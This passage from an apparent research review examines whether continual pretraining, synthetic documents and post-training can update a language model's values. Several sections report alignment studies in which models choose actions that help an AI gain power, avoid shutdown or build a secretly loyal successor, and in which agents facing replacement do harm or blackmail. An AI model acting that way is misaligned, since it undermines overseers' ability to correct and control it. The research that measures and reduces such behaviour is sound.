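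The first finding is weaker than it seems. In one comparison, the researchers added later decades to a corpus that began in the 1950s but checked each result against a 1950s survey, and there is little reason to expect text from the 1990s to improve that match. The second finding is a more serious problem for updating a model's values with recent text. If published writing lags behind attitudes or fluctuates around them, text from 2026 won't necessarily give a model the attitudes of 2026.

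The occupation results suggest the same thing. Agreement with job figures varied across the models in nearly the same pattern, whether the figures came from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s. The researchers conclude that continued pretraining mainly strengthens long-lasting patterns in the language rather than the attitudes of a particular moment. The abstract gives no corpus sizes or correlation figures, so the size of the mismatch is unclear. Results from BERT also may not apply to models many times larger.

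### Text from whole centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied moral values more directly. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B and 70B on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models. The corpus totals 38 gigabytes, or very roughly a billion tokens per century on average, but the text is unevenly divided among the centuries. The paper charts the amount for each century but doesn't give the numbers.

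The researchers then used GPT-4 to select about 3,000 examples that expressed no values and referred to no particular time, and trained the models on them to follow instructions. They wanted to make the models usable as assistants without overwriting the century's attitudes with modern ones. A developer could use the same approach to restore a model's assistant behavior after continual pretraining on recent text.

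To compare the models, Qiu and colleagues compiled 5,104 questions on moral dilemmas, moral priorities and worldviews, and condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers. Models from centuries far apart generally differed more in worldview than models from neighboring centuries. Models from all nine centuries scored similarly on basic moral priorities such as care and fairness. The paper shows these similarities as colored grids, without exact values.

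One explanation is that basic morality has changed little since the 13th century. Another is that the training did not carry much of the old morality into the models, and the researchers say the models show only a limited ability to reflect historical trends. The measure also tends to hide differences, because it compares the directions of two lists of numbers that can't be negative, so even quite different models will look fairly similar.

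A sample answer supports the second explanation. When the researchers asked about the relation between God and the king, the 13th-century version of Llama 3 70B generated the answer that in many monarchies people consider the king to be appointed by God, which is how a modern encyclopedia would describe medieval belief. The 21st-century version generated the answer that it depends on culture and religion.

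The text was also not purely human-written, because the researchers used a language model, Mistral-7B, to correct scanning errors and translate old or foreign passages into modern English. This reduced differences of style between centuries, which helps to isolate values, but it may also have softened attitudes that were rare in Mistral-7B's training data. Cleaning a corpus this way before using it to update a model's values would undermine the effort to verify that people wrote it.

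Together with the other experiments, these results suggest that model size is not the main obstacle. Llama 3 8B tracked weekly changes in mood after training on less than 10 million tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version changed its stock characters after about the same amount. The study that measured moral positions used far more text, from periods much further apart, but found less change. No experiment tested both mood and morality in the same model, so differences in method may explain the contrast.

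Training from scratch avoids having to displace attitudes that a model already has. Luo and colleagues trained their 1913 model this way, with 7.24 billion parameters and about two and a half passes through a 54-billion-token corpus. The model was much less capable than Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. It scored 43% on a set of easy school science questions, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, though some of that gap may come from the questions' modern wording.

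A strict cutoff did not keep out all later material. Libraries had filed some journals under the year the series began, so the corpus included later volumes, and the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from them. Luo and colleagues did not measure the model's values, and they warn that social values from after 1913 could have leaked in without anyone noticing. Such values are harder to detect than facts, because someone has to think of the right question and judge the answer.

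### Changes of style or topic that look like changes of values

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that a few hundred examples are enough for a model to imitate period prose fairly well. In its main test, fine-tuned models fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell their output from real historical text. The paper tentatively concludes that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on text from the period. English has changed far less since 2022 than since 1913, so style should be a smaller problem when updating a model on recent text. It could still matter if the new text came mainly from one site with its own slang.

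Style can change test results even when the task stays the same. Luo and colleagues took questions from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and removed those that depended on modern topics. This hardly changed most of the models' scores. They then had a Claude model rewrite a sample of the remaining questions in the prose of the 1800s. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66% to 54%, and the 1913 model's rose from 36% to 40%. Style could also affect answers to survey questions, so an updated model might answer differently partly because the wording has become more or less familiar to it.

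Results also depend on how researchers collect a model's answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. Models pretrained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to given answers, but they could not match commercial models when the models had to write their own answers. A model updated on recent text could show the same gap between its survey answers and its free writing.

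The best way to avoid these confusions is to keep the sources constant. In the weekly Twitter experiment, the same people wrote the tweets throughout, so no change of site or membership could explain the results. In *ProgressGym*, by contrast, more than two thirds of the text by length comes from a single collection of legal documents. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of sources changes over time, so a difference between two centuries may partly be a difference between legal and literary writing.

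Taking text from the same people doesn't keep the topics the same, since they tweeted about different things before and during the pandemic. Researchers could check for this by separating the survey questions that the new text discusses from those it barely mentions. If the model's answers moved with public opinion only on the discussed questions, it might just be repeating its training text, as the partisan versions of GPT-2 often did.

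## Experiments with small sets of purpose-written documents

The experiments described so far used text that people wrote for their own reasons. Other researchers choose a value first and then have documents written to convey it. Their results show how little text can shift a model when every document promotes the same value, which suggests a minimum for how much ordinary writing an update would need.

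An early example is OpenAI's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). Solaiman and Dennison wrote down the positions they wanted a model to take on sensitive topics such as violence, health and injustice, then put together 80 question-and-answer texts reflecting those positions, of 40 to 340 words each. The set came to about 120 kilobytes, or perhaps 30,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-3 models gave answers that human raters judged closer to the stated positions than the original models' answers. The improvement grew with model size, up to the largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

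This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the test questions were similar to those in the training texts. Continual pretraining to update a model's values would instead use documents that aren't written as answers to questions.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Most newer experiments use synthetic documents, which a language model generates for training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on accounts of well-behaved AI systems makes a model behave better. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

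Tice and colleagues measured behavior with 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma with two possible actions. The aligned action respects what developers and users want, while the misaligned one would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. They asked each question in eight forms, combining four wordings with both orders of the answers, and counted how often the model chose the misaligned action.

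Other language models wrote thousands of documents, including research papers, news articles and film plots, about AIs in situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. In one set of documents the AI takes the aligned action, and in the other it takes the misaligned one. Each document explains why the AI rejected the alternative. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training text.

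The late-stage version comes closest to a value refresh. The researchers took a finished base model and trained it on 1 billion more tokens, half from synthetic documents and half replayed from midtraining. They raised the learning rate back to its midtraining peak, then lowered it to zero. Every version went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and then about 270,000 preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

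The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had no system prompt, the standing instruction a developer can place before a conversation.

| Synthetic documents in training | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Aligned, throughout training | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
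| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Aligned, late stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Misaligned, throughout training | 50.8% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Misaligned, late stage only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

After post-training, the late-stage version did almost as well as the version that had aligned documents throughout training (15.2% against 13.2%), and it used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The untreated model, at 34.9%, is an imperfect control because it didn't get the extra billion tokens. The late-stage version with misaligned documents is a better control because it got the same amount of text at the same point in training. It ended at 45.7%, so the content of the documents must explain most of the difference.

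The placement of the documents in training also seems to have mattered. When the researchers spread the same 500 million tokens of aligned documents through midtraining, the rate after post-training was 24.2%. This result suggests that recent text would have more influence at the end of training, which the lag studies could not establish. But Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and the late-stage version also had more training overall.

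Post-training weakened the late-stage shift toward misaligned choices more than the one toward aligned choices. The base models' prompts told them they were AIs, so the fairest comparison is with post-trained models given a similar system prompt. In those models, about 60% of the aligned shift remained, but only about a quarter of the misaligned shift. Post-training rewards good behavior, which probably helped the aligned shift last. If so, recent public attitudes that conflict with a developer's post-training could fade faster than those that agree with it.

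The model trained with misaligned documents throughout ended up less misaligned than the untreated model, which is hard to explain. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier to correct in post-training. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a model's final values will move in the direction of the added text.

The late-stage version lost a little general ability. Its average on seven tests was 0.47, compared with 0.49 for the untreated model, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.53 to 0.47. The late-stage version with misaligned documents kept an average of 0.49, so an extra stage of this length doesn't always lower the average, and some of the loss may be chance.

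These documents closely matched the test questions. Judging by the documents' average length, the late-stage run included roughly 250 of them for each of the 2,671 questions. Answers to questions without matching documents shifted by a similar amount, but those questions dealt with the same kinds of AI risk. The models hardly differed on a questionnaire about five broad personality traits.

Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of classic stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The fiction did much worse than the targeted documents, even though there was more of it. They suspect that too many of the tokens went to plot and scenery, or that the targeted documents resembled the test more.

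The effect also shrank on tests further from the training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained it to reason without any safety examples. On the scenario test, the version with aligned documents still did best and the version with misaligned documents worst, but the gaps were smaller. The two versions showed no consistent difference on tool-use tasks or more realistic conversations.

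In the conversations, both versions did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made alignment more prominent, whichever side they took. Similarly, refreshing a model with recent articles about immigration might change its answers on immigration just by making the subject more familiar. This is another reason to compare the refreshed model with one trained on older articles about the same subject.

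### Documents about animal welfare

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used far less text. They chose compassion for animals partly because ordinary post-training focuses little on it, which makes the effect of added text easier to see.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the documents from a template that combined randomly chosen institutions, fields and document types. They describe invented research in which attention to animal welfare leads to better results, as in a memo to a planning commission about wildlife-friendly building. None of them contains an instruction to care about animals. The standard template also includes the claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for nonhuman creatures.

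Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents expressing concern for animals, and another on about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs expressing the same concern. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. The test has 26 open questions, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes from a park. Another model grades each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, including whether it mentions harm to animals when the question doesn't.

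| First training | Score before unrelated training | After 2,500 unrelated examples | After 5,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage was initially 36 points. It fell to 6 points after 2,500 unrelated examples and was no longer statistically significant after 5,000.

The initial gap is weak evidence on whether documents are a better format, because the amounts of text were so different. The copy trained on question-and-answer pairs learned only from the answers, about 0.19 million relevant tokens, while the copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and present the result as a comparison of two complete training procedures.

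The gap closed after 5,000 examples partly because the other copy improved by 11 points during training that had nothing to do with animals, so the result also doesn't establish that the documents' influence had vanished. Scores on the test seem to rise with general skill at answering questions, since general instruction training alone raised the base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

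Another experiment in the same paper has a better control. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of the model on 2,700 animal welfare documents and another on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. After both copies were trained on 5,000 unrelated question-and-answer pairs, the first scored 55.7% and the second 44.8%. The same amount of unrelated training had removed the documents' advantage over question-and-answer pairs in the earlier experiment, but here the subject of the documents still made a difference of about 11 points.

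Training on the animal documents also changed the model in ways the documents didn't describe. The model became more compassionate toward people, although the documents never discussed them as objects of concern, and it deferred less to users. A refresh could likewise change values that its text barely mentions, and only a broad set of tests would reveal such changes.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of their documents, whereas Tice and colleagues found that much of the effect lasted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added documents to an already post-trained model and Tice and colleagues added them to a base model. One of their own experiments doesn't fit this explanation, because it started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and supervised fine-tuning still cut the scores sharply.

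The amount of text could be the reason instead. The late-stage run by Tice and colleagues used about 100 times as many synthetic tokens. It also updated the whole model, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only adapters. Longer post-training would be expected to remove more of the effect, but the models that kept more of it had gone through much longer post-training. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

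The results also depended on which model wrote the documents. With 1,000 documents from each of three models, all following the same template, the final score was 46.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. The researchers think Gemini's documents may be better. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own writing. The researchers also did only one training run for each set of documents.

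### Documents that explain a model's behavior

A Model Spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec before training them on examples of the behavior it describes. Examples alone can leave the underlying principle unclear. Someone who sees a friend choose the cheaper wine ten times doesn't know whether the friend is thrifty or just likes that wine.

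They demonstrated the method with cheese:

1. They wrote two Model Specs containing the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained them by the value of affordable things, and the other by a liking for American culture.
2. They generated documents discussing each spec, and trained one copy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on each set.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed the cheese preferences.
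4. They tested both copies on subjects that had nothing to do with cheese.

The first copy preferred affordable options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had trained on the same chats, so the difference must have come from the documents.

The researchers also tested copies of the model trained on the documents and general instruction data but not the cheese chats. These copies showed the intended values less strongly, probably because the documents and chats teach different things. The documents connect the preferences to a principle, and the chats train the model to act on those preferences in its own answers. Without the documents, the chats might have taught the model only which cheeses to prefer.

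The same combination worked in a more serious test, in which a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Li and colleagues trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about self-preservation and ethical judgment, then on simple conversations demonstrating good behavior. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone brought the rate close to these levels.

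According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026), the documents had to explicitly present a behavior as a consequence of a value. Mentioning both in the same text wasn't enough. In ordinary writing, opinion columns usually give reasons, but most posts and news reports don't.

The cheese experiment suggests that refreshing a base model could influence how it generalizes from later demonstrations. If a developer's example answers are compatible with both older and newer attitudes, the recent text might shift the model toward the newer ones. But if the examples clearly express the older attitudes, they would work against the recent text's influence.

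Anthropic has used a similar method on its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs significantly reduced misaligned behavior. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, lowered the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

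Fiction worked much better here than it did for Tice and colleagues. The models were more capable, but the stories were also different. Many of those in the larger set narrated the character's thoughts and reasons, while Tice and colleagues had mostly added a well-behaved AI to the plots of existing books. If the stories explain the better result, a recent novel that follows its characters' moral reasoning could contain more text that conveys values than you would expect from its plot.

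The method is also hard to get right. A team at Google DeepMind tried it on Gemini 3 Flash for weeks without positive results, and the model often suffered severe losses of ability, but the team eventually improved results on most of its safety tests. Its early models could name the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, another sign that a refresh might change survey answers more than free writing.

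### First-person reactions

People often reveal their values in passing, for instance by complaining about a neighbor or apologizing for something they don't think was wrong. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can acquire a belief from reactions that almost never state it.

The beliefs came from cognitive behavioral therapy, which holds that a few core beliefs about the self shape how a person responds to events. Wu and colleagues used six of these beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. They had GPT-4o write brief reactions to 173 everyday situations from the standpoint of each belief. Each belief had about 343 reactions, and at most 1.2% of them contained words naming it. The researchers then trained a separate adapter for each belief on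 ten post-trained models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

The questionnaire used to test the models offers six replies to each item, one for each belief. The analysis covered five kinds of question that were absent from the training examples, such as how the speaker would cope with an event, what they would remember about it and how they would explain it. Before training, an average of 16.7% of replies matched a given belief, the share expected by chance. After training, the average was between 31% and 41%, depending on the model.

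Training on neutral replies to the same situations did not produce this pattern. The researchers also split the replies by how easily a reader could infer the belief. Training on the less obvious half caused a somewhat smaller shift, but the shift spread to the other kinds of question in the same proportion.

The change also affected behavior. Models trained on reactions from an "incapable" speaker knew about as much as their "capable" counterparts, but chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often on factual questions that both could answer correctly.

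These are the most encouraging results for a refresh, because the text was so short and indirect. But beliefs about one's own worth are different from moral or political positions. The training was also supervised fine-tuning on conversational replies, with no further training afterward to test whether the change would last. And a model wrote every reply to express the same belief, whereas any real collection of human reactions would express many.

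### From purpose-written documents to ordinary writing

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) lists the common steps for producing synthetic documents as writing one specification, dividing it into target facts or values, and generating many varied documents that each reinforce some of them without contradicting the rest. A year of newspapers or forum posts would differ from such a corpus in almost every respect.

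One difference is dilution, because only part of ordinary writing expresses values. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the training replies with neutral ones, the model's answers became less specific to the intended belief, and this effect grew with the share replaced. The poor results from rewritten classics also suggest that dilution weakens training. But dilution doesn't necessarily remove the effect, since the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* worked without discussing the situations in the test.

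People also disagree with one another. A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken training. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability *p* on some question, and that a share *q* of the relevant text supports "yes". If training affects only the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the average push from the next-word loss is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = q - p, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

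If a model starts by giving "yes" a probability of 0.50 and every document supports "yes", the average push toward "yes" is 0.50. If public opinion has moved to 55% "yes" and the text reflects it exactly, most of the individual updates cancel out. The average push is then only 0.05, a tenth as strong, and it shrinks further as the model approaches 0.55. A real model is far more complicated, but much of the efficiency of purpose-written documents probably comes from their being one-sided.

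That same one-sidedness would be a fault in a refresh, because the model should also learn the disagreement in the text. With enough training, documents that all support "yes" would push the model toward 100% when the right answer is 55%.

Wu and colleagues found that replies expressing a second belief weakened the intended one more than neutral replies did, by 6.2 points on their measure of specificity. This is bad for a developer who wants to instill one belief, but it may be desirable in a refresh. Their test recorded only the model's top choice, so it can't show whether training on mixed text produces probabilities that match the mix. The earlier experiment with happy and sad tweets suggests that mixed text can do this, at least for mood.

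A third difference is that people rarely write about how an AI assistant should behave. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents attributing compassion to AI systems raised the model's score more than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. Wu and colleagues found a smaller difference. Llama 3.1 8B shifted by 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, and by 16.5 points when the same reactions were presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam. Text about other people can therefore change a model's answers about itself, though less efficiently.

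Continual pretraining may also change what a model reports about others without changing its own positions to match. The models Kutasov and colleagues studied gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" after training on documents about Claude. Training on recent human writing could create a similar gap between a model's estimates of public opinion and its own positions.

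Ordinary writing might work better in one respect, because thousands of unconnected people are less likely to share an accidental habit. Models wrote the documents in all of these newer experiments, and machine-written text tends to repeat patterns that its makers don't notice. The Google DeepMind team once generated examples in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification, and the resulting model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Researchers could test whether human writing avoids this problem by training one model on human-written articles about animal welfare and another on an equal amount of the synthetic text, but none of these studies made that comparison.

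## What post-training does to the shift

People almost always use a language model after post-training, so refreshing the base model matters only if the effect reaches the assistant. Post-training could keep the new values, hide them or replace them. The experiments with synthetic documents gave conflicting results on how much of a shift survives, and studies of post-training itself help explain when one would last.

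### How supervised fine-tuning sets a model's positions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, throughout post-training. They used 550 open questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

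They report two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability gets close to its highest or lowest value.

The researchers fine-tuned each base model on one public dataset, either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15.

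These changes match the attitudes in the datasets. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and the effect on attitudes is unintended. A refreshed base model fine-tuned on WildChat would therefore probably pick up GPT-3.5's tendency to stay neutral, whatever it had learned from recent text.

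Preference optimization usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms. PPO trains a separate model to score answers, DPO trains the model directly on pairs of answers, and SimPO is a simpler version of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. The table shows how much training with each algorithm on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs, changed the probability of a supportive answer.

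| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The researchers call these changes minimal. That is fair for abortion, but a rise of 0.27 on climate change isn't small compared with the 0.38 from supervised fine-tuning.

They attribute the generally weak effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs take much the same position and differ in length or tone. To test this, they generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. When training favored the supportive answers, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's values if the paired answers express opposing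 values, but the effect depends on the algorithm.

Similar evidence comes from much larger models, though it concerns safety. Google DeepMind researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, and found they behaved much like the finished models on tests of misaligned choices, refusals and cheating. The researchers attribute this behavior to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and warn that other model families may differ.

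None of this shows that two base models with different values would become the same after supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues didn't study pretraining, so they never varied the values a model started with. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared released models that shared a base but went through different post-training. It examined which moral and factual claims a model gives way on under pressure. A model's own checkpoint after DPO predicted this best, another model from the same base predicted it far less well, and the base predicted it worst. These results cover only when models yield, and the positions they take unprompted may follow a different pattern.

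Post-training can also make a model's answers less like the public's. Grief-Albert and colleagues found this in both answer-letter probabilities and free text, for Qwen3 models at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. So even if a refresh brought the base model's answers into line with a recent survey, the assistant's answers could still differ from it.

### Whether a later stage removes an earlier leaning

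In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the exact mix of opinions in the training data. They took OpinionQA questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as Democrats and Republicans, and wrote 25 variants of half the questions for training. They made 11 versions of the training set, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

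Three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, one added DPO, one added reinforcement learning, and two added both, in opposite orders.

If a model gives the first group's majority answer to *n*₁ questions and the second group's to *n*₂, its agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where *p* is the first group's share of the training examples. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its training data:

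$$\mathrm{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p, & p>0.5\\ p-\mathrm{Agr}(p), & p<0.5\end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer. On 100 test questions, the model chooses the Democratic answer 83 times, the Republican answer 15 times and another answer twice. Its agreement score is 83/98, or 0.85, and its amplification score is 0.15.

On questions the training set covered in different words, supervised fine-tuning alone gave average amplification scores of 0.13 to 0.17. DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave the lowest scores overall, between 0.00 and 0.08. On questions the training set didn't cover, the models leaned in the same direction as the data but usually less strongly.

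Some amplification is built into the score, because it counts only the model's top answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.70 on every question would score 1. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full answer distributions, the amplification shrank but didn't disappear. Post-training data that lean slightly toward older attitudes could therefore produce an assistant that leans toward them more strongly than the data do.

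The most relevant experiment for a refresh tested whether more training could remove a political leaning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B until their agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained each copy again on every mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all 11 to an even balance when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic, so the starting point hardly mattered. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the most one-sided copies reached balance only when the opposing party had a clear majority in the data. When reinforcement learning followed DPO, four of the 11 copies never reached balance with any mixture.

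Supervised fine-tuning on old data may therefore undo an earlier refresh. The risk should be greatest on questions whose answers appear directly in the old data, as they did in this experiment. Most post-training examples are about other topics, which may be why much of the shift in Tice and colleagues' models survived over two million of them. Liu and colleagues created the first leaning by supervised fine-tuning, and one created by continual pretraining could be easier or harder to remove.

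Deleting the opinionated examples from the old data might not be enough. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one on school mathematics, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination, even though the training data contained no opinion questions. Google DeepMind also reports that filtering supervised fine-tuning data often works poorly. Its researchers examined several traits, including confusion about the date, which is a concern for a developer who wants to update a model but reuses old examples.

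Later training may hide an earlier leaning without erasing it. Liu and colleagues took models whose second stage of training had reversed the leaning from the first, and scaled down the weight changes from the second stage. Between 48% and 59% of the answers that had favored one party switched to the other. When both stages had leaned the same way, at most 1% switched. The first leaning was evidently still in the weights, so post-training might hide refreshed values that further training could bring back, and a refresh might hide the old values in the same way.

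### The argument that models return to their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-training has only a weak influence on a model. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token the model gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 0.25 takes two, so lowering the next-word loss is the same as shrinking the compressed file. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset well and small ones less well.

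Suppose that a model compresses a large pretraining set *D*₁, a small post-training set *D*₂ and a still smaller set of new text *D*₃. As the amount of new text grows, the fit to both older sets gets worse. Under the theorem's assumptions, the two rates are related by

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses each set, and Θ means "in proportion to". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the post-training set, the fit to the post-training set worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

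Their first experiment tested whether models resist moving away from pretraining. They saved Llama models at three points during supervised fine-tuning and had each saved version answer new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from large (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions used different answers as training text, so the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

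The second experiment tested whether models revert to their earlier behavior. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the largest number of positive or safe examples performed best at first, declined fastest and ended up worst. The decline was sharp at first and then leveled off. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

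These results show that a small amount of opposing data can reverse fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that the models were returning to their pretraining, because the new examples themselves pushed the models in a definite direction. The theorem also treats the three sets as if the model compressed them all at once. In practice, the model trains on them in order, and the latest text can have far more influence than its size suggests. Ji and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test the theory over the whole of pretraining and alignment.

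The theorem depends on the amount of text, so a refresh gains no advantage from changing the base model by the same method as pretraining. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 12,000 times as many as a refresh on 500 million tokens would use. If Ji and colleagues are right, the refreshed values would also be easy to dislodge, and further training would tend to pull the model back toward the older text.

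Their claim is compatible with most of what the other studies found. Bhatia and colleagues measured what a model expresses right after supervised fine-tuning, and Ji and colleagues measured how easily further training reverses such changes. Fine-tuning can determine nearly all of a model's answers on immigration and still be easy to undo. This reversibility doesn't matter to most users, because nobody trains the model again before they use it. It does matter to companies that fine-tune a released model, since they could bring back attitudes that its developer thought were gone.

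The two accounts differ on what a developer should expect from neutral further training. If pretraining always outweighs later training, almost any new data should move a model toward its original values. Liu and colleagues found instead that the result depended on the method and on the opinions in the data, and that balanced DPO hardly moved the model. However, their models' original values were unknown, because before fine-tuning the base models nearly always chose the first answer listed.

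### Three ways to produce a refreshed assistant

A developer can refresh the base model and repeat post-training. This should give the most capable assistant, but it costs far more than the refresh itself if the post-training is extensive. The developer would also have to check the supervised fine-tuning data for old attitudes. Bhatia and colleagues' method would work for this, because they classified the stances of training examples in much the same way as those of models' answers.

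Training the finished assistant directly on recent text takes less compute but does more damage. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) tested a design close to a refresh. They collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, and trained both the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B on up to 1 billion tokens from them. They measured the models' abilities but not their values.

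On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, the assistant's strictest score fell from 35.3% to 29.2% after 100 million tokens and to 22.6% after 1 billion. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly.

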